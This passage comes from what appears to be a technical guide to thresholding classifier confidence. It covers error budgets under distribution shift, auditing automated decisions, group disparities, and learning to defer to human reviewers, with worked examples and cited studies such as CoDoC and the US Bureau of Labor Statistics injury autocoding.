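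| | Automated | Errors | Error rate | Errors in the 250 highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0 |
| Scores fall along with accuracy | 420 | 8 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Accuracy falls, scores stay high | 600 | 36 | 6% | 2 |
| The ranking degrades | 600 | 36 | 6% | 15 |

If the scores fall along with accuracy, clerks have more to read, but the error rate stays within the 2% limit. If accuracy falls and the scores stay high, too many errors pass the threshold, but the operator can raise it because the highest scores are still reliable. If the ranking degrades so that errors are as common among the highest scores as elsewhere, no threshold brings the error rate back to 2%, and the operator needs a different score or a retrained classifier.

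The automated share stays at its calibration value of 60% in both failures, so the operator needs correct labels for some of the automated complaints to notice either one. Sorting those complaints by score then shows which failure it is.

Some changes don't affect the scores. Suppose that from June the company has the delivery department handle refund requests for late parcels instead of billing. Customers write the same messages, so the classifier gives them the same scores and automates the same share, but every one of these requests that it sends to billing is now wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if inputs and labels can both change freely, more unlabelled cases describe the new inputs more precisely but can't reveal their labels.

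Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the features of new cases with those of old ones. These tests detect changes in the inputs, but such changes may not affect accuracy. In one of Brom's experiments, voice-assistant commands switched from Portuguese to English, and the accuracy of the automated cases changed by only 0.1 percentage points. In another, two pairs of intents swapped labels while the inputs stayed the same, and accuracy fell by 9.5 points.

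### Confidence on distorted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence methods on shifted data. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on similar photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. The table gives the median and 75th-percentile ECE across distortions on CIFAR-10.

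| Method | Median distortion | Worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, still helped, but much less when the distortion was severe. When the researchers replaced some input values in ad-click data with random ones, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage on images did not come from its size alone.

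Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers that identified ten classes of bacteria from DNA and were right about 80% of the time. They then mixed in DNA from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions that a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 would accept were right. Distance scores can screen out some inputs from classes the classifier was not trained on.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the risk-coverage trade-off on CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, and on a cancer detection task where the test tissue slides came from a different hospital than the training slides. The accuracy of accepted cases fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the corruption became stronger, and also on the slides from the other hospital. They conclude that abstaining no longer isolates the easy inputs. The ranking probably did get worse, but the gap alone doesn't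 prove it, because lower overall accuracy widens the gap even when the error AUROC stays the same.

### New languages and typing errors

Brom tested a more ordinary change by setting a threshold for Jev on English commands, with a target of 95% accuracy, and applying it to the same commands in 51 other language varieties. The threshold met the target in only eight of them, whether Brom had chosen it by the observed accuracy, the Beta rule or Learn then Test.

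The threshold accepted more than 99% of the English commands, and 96.2% of those answers were right, so accuracy could fall by 1.2 points before it missed the target. The threshold held in every language where Jev's accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, and failed in every language where it fell by 1.2 or more. The losses ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 points and were largest in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh.

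Good calibration did not keep the threshold from failing. Jev's ECE was between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language, so its average confidence was always within three percentage points of its accuracy. But three points is more than twice the threshold's margin, which an operator can calculate in advance by subtracting the target accuracy from the accuracy on the accepted calibration cases.

Brom also set a separate threshold for Laya in each language, using 1,000 labelled commands for each. For the version without fine-tuning, Learn then Test met the target in 35 of the 51 languages but typically automated only 45 commands in 1,000. Choosing thresholds by observed accuracy automated 257 but met the target in only three languages. Some of the remaining failures may be due to chance, since Brom checked each language on just 1,000 other commands.

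Typing errors and other noise caused similar failures even when the language stayed the same. Brom set thresholds with the Beta rule on clean text and applied them to commands with typing errors in about 10% of the words, some words in the wrong order, and no capitals, punctuation or accents. All the thresholds met the 95% target on clean text. The last column gives the percentage of calibration samples whose threshold missed it on the noisy text.

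| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 75% |
| Laya fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Laya fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 97% |

Jev was more accurate in English than in Portuguese, yet its English thresholds failed more often, probably because they accepted nearly every command and so couldn't filter out the ones that noise had made harder. The Portuguese thresholds had to be stricter to meet the target even on clean text.

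A single typo can also change a prediction that has a high score. Brom searched for the most damaging single typo in each of 200 Portuguese commands and changed the fine-tuned Laya's answer on 27.5% of them. In one, a question about a cat groomer, misspelling "existe" as "exiate" changed the answer from the right intent, with a score of 0.9993, to playing a game, with a score of 0.92, so a system with a threshold of 0.90 would have started a game.

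It is hard to predict which changes to the input will reduce accuracy. A version of Laya that Brom had trained to recognise fake news in Portuguese classified 98% of articles correctly. Typing errors lowered its accuracy by half a point, but removing the punctuation lowered it by 34 points, because the fake articles in the training data had more exclamation marks and quotation marks. A new web form that strips punctuation could cause a similar loss.

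Adding noise to half of the training examples recovered about half of the lost accuracy on noisy Portuguese commands, with no detectable loss on clean ones. The calibration set needs noisy examples too, because if the operator corrects its spelling or leaves out the messy cases, the threshold will be too low for real messages.

### An acceptable average can hide a bad group

Suppose 1,000 automated complaints contain 20 errors, so the system meets its 2% error budget. If 950 of the complaints come from private customers and 50 from business customers, and each group has 10 errors, the error rate is about 1% for private customers and 20% for business customers. The overall rate also depends on the mix of customers. If business customers send 200 of every 1,000 automated complaints, it rises to about 4.8%, even though the classifier is no worse for either group.

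A low overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on some groups of inputs. After temperature scaling, Laya's expected calibration error (ECE) on Portuguese commands was 0.045 overall in Brom's tests, but 0.312 on commands about dates and times.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five image and text datasets that abstaining on low-confidence cases can widen differences in accuracy between groups. In each dataset, some attribute is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so an X-ray classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the patients who haven't been treated yet, whom a hospital most needs to find.

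Withholding the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it did not reliably help the worst-performing group. On the sentence-pair task MNLI, withholding the least confident half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system withheld more. On the other three datasets, the worst group gained little or had mixed results.

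Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score if a prediction is right and the negative of that score if it is wrong. Their score is zero when a two-class classifier is completely unsure. A threshold of τ withholds every case with a margin between −τ and τ, which leaves the confident correct predictions above τ and the confident errors below −τ.

Suppose the margins in a large group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The margins in a small group, which makes up 10% of cases, follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.25 and the same standard deviation. The table shows the effect of a threshold of 1.

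| | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Large group | 84% | 96% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% |
| Average | 80% | 91% |

Most of the small group's curve lies below zero, so raising the threshold removes correct predictions faster than errors. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this kind, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the classifier is right on at least half of the group's cases, and falls steadily otherwise. They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of correct and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of the MSP gave similar results, so changing the score may not solve the problem.

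Training the classifier to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss worked better. This made accuracy much more even across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst group as well. But it requires training data labelled by group.

An operator who can't retrain the classifier can set a separate threshold for each group or class, but this takes many labels. To be 95% sure of 95% accuracy in ten groups at once, the operator needs at least 104 accepted cases from each group, all error-free, or 1,040 in total. For 99% accuracy, the total is 5,280. If one group supplies only 2% of accepted cases, a random sample would need about 5,200 accepted cases to include 104 from that group, so sampling each group separately takes fewer labels.

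The system can always apply a separate threshold for each predicted class, but it can apply one for each group only if it has the group label at decision time. Group thresholds also can't help with a group like the worst one in CelebA, where the most confident predictions are the least reliable, so the operator has to send all of that group's cases to people.

### Auditing the automated cases

The cases that clerks review can't show how the automated ones are doing, because the system selected them for their low scores. After the change in refund policy, clerks might find the usual 15% of errors among the complaints they read, while confident errors about late parcels go straight to billing. The operator therefore has to audit a random sample of the automated cases:

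1. Select each automated case for the audit with a fixed probability, using a random number and not the score or the customer.
2. Have a person label the selected cases without seeing the classifier's answer.
3. Count the errors and compute the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate.
4. Compare the bound with the error budget, and look at the errors by group and by score.

Suppose the company audits 300 automated complaints and finds no errors. Solving (1 − b)^300 = 0.05 gives an upper bound b of 0.0099, so the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of audited cases. With one error in 300, the bound is about 1.6%; with three, it is 2.6%; and with six, it is 3.9%.

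The bound describes only the period in which the sampled cases arrived. If the company automates 600 complaints a week and audits 5% of them, it needs ten weeks to collect 300 audited cases, and a fault that began in the ninth week would barely affect the total. Each week's results therefore also need a quick, separate check.

Suppose the usual error rate is 2% and the company wants to know if it has tripled. With 30 audited complaints a week, an alarm at three or more errors goes off by chance in about 2% of normal weeks and detects a 6% error rate in 27% of weeks. With 100 audited complaints and an alarm at six or more errors, false alarms are slightly rarer and the alarm detects the 6% rate in 56% of weeks. The company would probably notice the fault within two weeks instead of a month. Whether that is worth labeling 70 more complaints a week depends on how much harm the extra errors do,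 and in this example there are about 24 of them a week.

### Resetting the threshold as conditions change

Brom tested responses to such a change on streams of 9,000 commands, which a trained version of Laya handled with a 95% accuracy target. In some streams, commands on topics missing from the training data began to arrive partway through. In others, two pairs of intents swapped labels. People labelled every command below the threshold and a random 5% of the automated ones. The table gives the percentage of 500-command windows after the change with accuracy below the target.

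| Response | New topics | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Retrain when the audit indicates a fault | 86% | 93% |
| Retrain every 3,000 commands | 83% | 62% |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each score level | 57% | 38% |
| Reset the threshold in every window | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold with Learn then Test in every window worked best under both changes. In a later run, Brom repeated the method of re-estimating accuracy at each score level but gave old labels less weight, which reduced failures to 26% and 22%. Using recent labels therefore seems to matter more than the choice of method.

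Retraining in response to the audit worked poorly because the audit was small. It supplied only about 25 labels per window, and the system retrained only when confidence that there was a fault reached 99%. The first retraining typically came about 1,900 commands after the new topics appeared and 2,800 after the labels swapped.

Resetting the threshold required many more labels than retraining. In the streams with new topics, people labelled 302 of every 1,000 commands with resetting, compared with 110 when the audit triggered retraining. In the streams with swapped labels, they labelled 572, compared with 133. More than a third of the windows with new topics still missed the target after resetting. Brom concludes that after a change this large, a person has to decide what to do about the model.

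An operator who resets the threshold has to weight the two kinds of label by how they were sampled. Suppose an audit of a 5% sample of automated complaints finds one error in 30, and clerks find 10 errors among the 100 complaints just below the threshold. Each audited complaint represents 20, so the better estimate of the error rate for a threshold low enough to include both groups is (20 + 10)/(600 + 100), or 4.3%. Pooling the labels without weights would give 11/130, or 8.5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply directly to weighted counts.

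### Methods built for shifted data

Some methods try to set or check a threshold for new conditions without new labels. Most assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input does not. The operator can then give more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common.

Suppose 80% of the accepted calibration complaints are about parcels, with a 1% error rate, and 20% are about logging in, with a 4% error rate. The overall error rate is 1.6%. If the two kinds are equally common in use, each parcel complaint gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each login complaint a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the estimate rises to 2.5%. In practice, the operator doesn't know these weights and has to estimate them by comparing old and new unlabelled cases.

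*Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled new cases to certify the error rate at a threshold, and refuses if it can't. It assumes covariate shift, and also that no kind of input is more than a fixed number of times as common in use as in the calibration data. If the calibration data contains no gift-card complaints, for example, the method assumes that none will appear in use. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) also assumes covariate shift, but allows for some past cases having no label. A lender, for example, learns whether a loan would go bad only if it grants the loan.

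A different assumption is label shift, where the classes become more or less common but the cases within each class look the same as before. Calibrating each class separately still works under this assumption. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* found that prediction sets built this way stayed close to their intended coverage in every class under pure label shift.

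In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) tried to improve the ranking instead. They wanted one score to catch errors on familiar inputs, altered inputs and inputs from unknown classes. Because rescaling the logits can reorder softmax scores, they proposed two scores based on margins between the raw logits. In their tests, these were more reliable than existing scores, even under moderate shifts. But they compared the scores on the test data and left the choice of threshold to later work, so an operator who uses either score still needs labelled cases from the new conditions to set a threshold.

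*Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarises earlier results showing that, when the shift can take any form, a guarantee requires either an assumption about how the old and new data are related or a system that is allowed to abstain. Abstaining helps with inputs that look unfamiliar, but not with the refund messages, which look exactly like the ones billing used to handle.

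## The cases left to people and the errors of the whole system

An error budget covers only the automated decisions. The people who handle the other cases make mistakes too, and the choice of score and threshold determines which cases they get. An operator who wants fewer errors overall has to count both the classifier's errors and theirs.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints and allows a 2% error rate among the automated ones. The table compares two confidence scores that both result in the full 2% error rate.

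| | Weaker score | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Automated complaints | 7,000 | 8,500 |
| Errors among them (2%) | 140 | 170 |
| Complaints left to clerks | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Clerks' error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Clerks' errors | 150 | 150 |
| All errors | 290 | 320 |

The better score halves the reviews but adds 30 errors. That saves 50 reviews per extra error, so the company gains only if an error costs it less than 50 reviews do. If the clerks' error rate had stayed at 5%, total errors would have dropped to 245.

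The clerks' error rate can double without any clerk getting worse. If they always got the 1,500 easier complaints right, giving those to the model leaves the clerks with the same 150 errors among half as many cases. The model gets 30 of the easier complaints wrong, so total errors rise from 150 to 180.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested several ways of dividing CIFAR-10 images between a classifier and a simulated person, whose answers they drew from those of real annotators. The person was right on 95.2% of all images. With a method that automated 79% of the images, the classifier and person together got 95.1% right, and with one that automated 52%, they got 96.3% right. Their figures imply that the person was right on about 91% of the images the first method left to people and 93% of those the second did.

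Reviewers' mistakes also distort audits. If 300 automated complaints contain 6 errors and the auditing clerk mislabels 5% of the other 294, the audit shows about 21 errors, or 7% instead of 2%. A second person should therefore check every case where the clerk and the classifier disagree. To measure the clerks' error rate, the company also needs independent labels for a random sample of the cases they reviewed.

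### Who is more likely to be right

The scores described so far estimate whether the model is right, but a review helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of being right on each of two complaints. A clerk would route the first, about a gift card, correctly 98% of the time. The second says only "My order was wrong, please sort it out", and a clerk without the order record would route it correctly 60% of the time. Review raises the chance of a correct decision by 18 percentage points for the first complaint and lowers it by 20 for the second.

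Let c be the model's chance of being right, h the person's, and r the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Automation has an expected cost of 1 − c errors, and review costs 1 − h + r. The operator should therefore automate when

c > h − r

For a perfect reviewer, h is 1, so this becomes the earlier cost rule. If r is 0.05, the threshold is 0.93 for the gift-card complaint and 0.55 for the vague one.

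The performance gap between a person and a model can vary widely within one job. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared a model with one emergency physician on chest X-rays. The model's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the physician's for collapsed lungs, but about the same for lung opacities.

Estimating h requires past cases with both the clerk's answer and a separately verified correct one. Many companies have only the clerk's answer and use it as the correct label, so every clerk appears to make no errors.

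### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced learning to defer, in which a model learns when to pass a case on by taking into account how the next decision-maker performs, which an ordinary reject option ignores. In the paper's experiments, learning to defer gave higher overall accuracy than a reject option at each rate of deferral, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker and the model working alone.

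Mozannar and Sontag's network has one output per class and another for deferring, with a softmax over all of them. For one training example, the loss is

L = −log p_y − [m = y] log p_d

where p_y is the probability on the correct class, p_d is the probability on deferring, and [m = y] is 1 if the person's answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. If the person was wrong, only the first term remains, so the network learns to classify the example itself. If the person was right, raising either probability lowers the loss.

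They proved that the ideal outputs are the true class probabilities and the person's chance of being right, all divided by their sum. Suppose a complaint is 70% likely to be about billing and 30% likely to be about delivery, and a clerk is right 90% of the time. The ideal outputs are then 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for billing, 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for delivery and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferring. Deferring has the highest value, so the clerk decides. If the clerk were right only 60% of the time, the values would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system would choose billing.

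A simpler method trains the classifier as usual, trains a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and compares the two models' confidence. It follows the same rule, but the classifier also learns from cases that it will never decide. This reduced accuracy most when training data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, the simpler method got 62.3% of cases right overall and the joint method 70.1%. The simulated person in that test was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five, but an operator is unlikely to find skills divided so cleanly. On a set of tweets, the two methods were about equally accurate.

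Combining a classifier with a person can also widen the gap in error rates between groups, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. For the task of identifying hateful or offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. The rate for African-American English was 23 percentage points higher with the classifier alone and 3 points higher with a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. When the simpler method combined the classifier and the person, the difference rose to 45 points. An operator therefore has to measure group differences in the final decisions and can't infer them from the separate results for the model and the reviewers.

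With several reviewers, the system can also choose which one gets a case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains one model for the whole team, which takes a reviewer's identity as an input and predicts whether that reviewer will be right. Training needs only one reviewer's answer per past case, which suits a company where only one clerk reads each complaint.

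### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic models they buy. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC to work with these models unchanged (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022). *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that CoDoC doesn't need the image and learns from three facts about each past case: the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease.

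CoDoC estimates how the model's scores were distributed for each combination of diagnosis and clinician's opinion, and smooths those estimates. It then computes an "advantage" at each score, meaning how much better the clinician would do than the model, given a weight that balances missed disease against false alarms. It defers to the clinician where the advantage is positive, typically in a band of middle scores. Without smoothing, several bands can fit a small set of past cases equally well. Smoothing improved results with fewer than 1,000 cases but made almost no difference with large sets.

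The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. Two radiologists had read each mammogram, with a third opinion where necessary. The table shows two versions of CoDoC, one that defers to a single reader and one that defers to the full double reading.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
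| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC with a single reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC passed the cases it deferred to double reading, it matched or beat the usual procedure on both measures with a third of the reads. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded percentages in the table imply about 20%. They also describe the single-reader version, which automated about 85% of cases, as more accurate than double reading, but it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. In their statistical tests, they counted a loss of up to five percentage points as "non-inferior", which is a generous allowance for missed cancers.

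The researchers also tested five commercial tuberculosis models on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. All five were better than the radiologists, yet for three of them, deferring some cases to radiologists still raised the share of healthy people cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Deferral did not improve the two strongest models. To check whether a better rule would help, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and fitted them on the test cases. Even this gave almost no gain, so the models' scores contained little information about when a radiologist would do better. An operator can run the same check on past cases before paying for reviews.

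All these results come from historical records. The radiologists were reading a normal mix of images, so the results can't show how they would perform if they read only difficult ones. The Dutch mammography study has the same limitation.

### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a system of this kind for its annual injury survey. The survey collects more than 200,000 short descriptions, such as one of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet floor and fractured an arm. The agency codes each description for the occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the primary and secondary sources of harm. People assigned every code until the 2014 survey. Since then, the agency says, a classifier has assigned a code when its confidence exceeds a preset threshold.

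Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* how the agency looked for that threshold. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the correct codes. For every threshold from 0 to 100%, the agency combined the classifier's codes above it with the human codes below it, and compared the result with the experts' codes. It looked for the threshold with the best overall quality, so it counted the errors of both people and the classifier. The method doesn't count saved labour as a benefit, so an agency that also wanted to reduce costs would set the threshold lower.

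The next table gives accuracy on the 1,000 cases, then the percentage of codes that the classifier assigned in selected survey years. The percentages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

| Code | Classifier right | People right | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% | 26 | 75 | 86 | 90 | 65 | 83 | 89 |
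| Nature | 88.2% | 82.0% | 0 | 70 | 94 | 94 | 73 | 95 | 72 |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% | 0 | 68 | 93 | 91 | 70 | 95 | 82 |
| Source | 65.8% | 62.7% | 0 | 25 | 74 | 71 | 50 | 92 | 84 |
| Secondary source | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 73 | 94 | 79 |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% | 0 | 14 | 59 | 73 | 66 | 93 | 81 |

The classifier was more accurate than people on all five codes tested, but the agency still expanded its use gradually. The automated share rose after the agency switched to neural networks in 2018 and to a newer type in 2021. *Measure* recommends moving slowly and continually rechecking a held-back sample of cases.

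The automated share fell in 2020 because the agency sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to people. This rule handled an unfamiliar kind of case without relying on the classifier's confidence, and the agency dropped it once the training data included such cases. The share fell again in 2023, when a new system of injury codes took effect. Occupation, which uses a separate system, was the only code whose automated share rose that year.

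In Measure's comparison, the classifier got 38% of event codes wrong and people got 48% wrong. Some of these errors come from data uncertainty or inconsistent labelling, since *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) reports that two experts coding the same description agree only about 70% of the time. The accuracy figures predate the newest classifier, and the yearly automation shares are given without error rates, so we can't tell from the growth in automation whether the statistics became more accurate.

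For published statistics, it also matters whether errors cancel out. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* reports that a planned change in coding procedures unexpectedly moved many responses into one catch-all occupation in 2024. The note doesn't attribute this to automation, but an automatic coder could cause the same problem by repeating one mistake thousands of times. Scattered errors at the same overall rate would distort the totals less because they would partly cancel out.

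### When reviewers see the model's answer

A reviewer can judge a case independently or see the model's answer first. *CheXaid* compared the two with 13 physicians in South Africa who diagnosed tuberculosis in patients with HIV. Their accuracy was 60% without the model and 65% when they saw its prediction and a visual explanation.

The model is wrong more often on deferred cases, so clerks who accept its answers there can make more errors than they would alone. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of the 1,500 complaints left to clerks, and clerks working alone are wrong on 10%. If clerks accept the model's answer on a random fifth of these complaints, their error rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, or 210 errors instead of 150. An operator can test for this by hiding the model's answer on a random half of the deferred cases and comparing the clerks' error rates on the two halves.

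In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let the system choose between using the model's answer, sending the case to a radiologist, and sending it to a radiologist along with the model's answer. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without the model.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
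| Model alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists who see the model's answer | 92.3% |
| Ordinary learning to defer | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer, with a choice of whether to show the answer | 97.5% |

The best system sent 38% of decisions to radiologists. It did equally well when its only input was the name of the condition, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. A fixed choice for each of the 14 conditions could therefore have achieved the same gain without judging individual images. The result needs a larger test with individual radiologists, because it comes from the best of many versions on a small dataset and the researchers pooled the radiologists' answers into one.

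Workload also affects reviewers' accuracy. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical. Their system counts the cases it has sent to a person and accounts for likely fatigue before sending another. In one of their simulations, the person starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% after a short warm-up, and declines towards 70%. The system outperformed methods that assume constant skill, but only with simulated people whose accuracy followed such curves. A lighter workload could offset some of the harm of leaving people the harder cases, since clerks with half as many complaints have more time and energy for each.

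### When review capacity is the limit

If clerks can read only 1,500 of every 10,000 complaints, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 15% of recent complaints fall below. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require labels, but measuring the resulting error rate does. If that rate is above the allowed limit, the company needs more clerks, a better score or classifier, or permission to let some complaints wait.

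The best confidence score can depend on how much people can review, so operators should compare scores at that amount. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compared ways of choosing which parts of medical images a person should check. When people could check 10%, a rule that concentrated on the riskiest pixels removed 43% of errors, while a single threshold on Monte Carlo dropout removed 15%. At 20%, a rule that adjusted the threshold for each image removed slightly more errors than the riskiest-pixel rule (61.3% against 60.7%).

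Reviewing the least confident cases can also waste limited capacity. In this invented example, the clerks can read 150 of 1,000 complaints.

| Kind of complaint | Number | Model right | Clerk right | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 700 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Vague | 150 | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| Gift card | 150 | 70% | 98% | 28 |

If clerks review the complaints the classifier is least confident about, they get the vague ones, and about 120 errors remain in total. Sending them the gift-card complaints instead leaves 85 errors with the same number of reviews.

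Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, proved that when each party must handle a fixed share of cases, it is best to give the person those where their expected accuracy exceeds the model's by the most. If the model is better everywhere, the person gets the cases where its lead is smallest. The difference in expected accuracy at the cut-off is the average number of errors that one more review would avoid. In the example, the next review would go to a vague complaint and avoid 0.05 errors on average, so another clerk is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 20 reviews.

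In tests that paired a human annotator with an image classifier, the method made fewer errors than randomly assigning the same shares of cases to each. Random assignment is a weak baseline, so the tests don't show how much the method improves on a threshold on the MSP. Assigning cases in batches of 100 led to slightly fewer errors than assigning them one at a time, but added a delay.

A fixed threshold also ignores how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, proved that the threshold should fall as the queue grows. In the earlier example, where an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95 if nobody is waiting. If sending one more case to review would delay others at a cost equal to three reviews, the total cost is four reviews and the threshold drops to 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. In a simulation with medical exam questions,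 taking the queue into account greatly reduced costs when reviewers fell behind but made no difference when they kept up.

The system starts without a calibration set and learns how reliable each confidence level is from completed reviews. It uses a lower bound on accuracy, because an early run of correct answers could otherwise make it stop reviewing a level too soon. In a run of 50,000 questions, 100 correct answers in a row at one level give a bound of 0.88, and it takes 258 in a row to reach 0.95. The method assumes that reviewers are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level stays constant. Once the system stops reviewing a level, it gets no more labels there, so the operator has to reserve some review capacity for random audits of automated cases.
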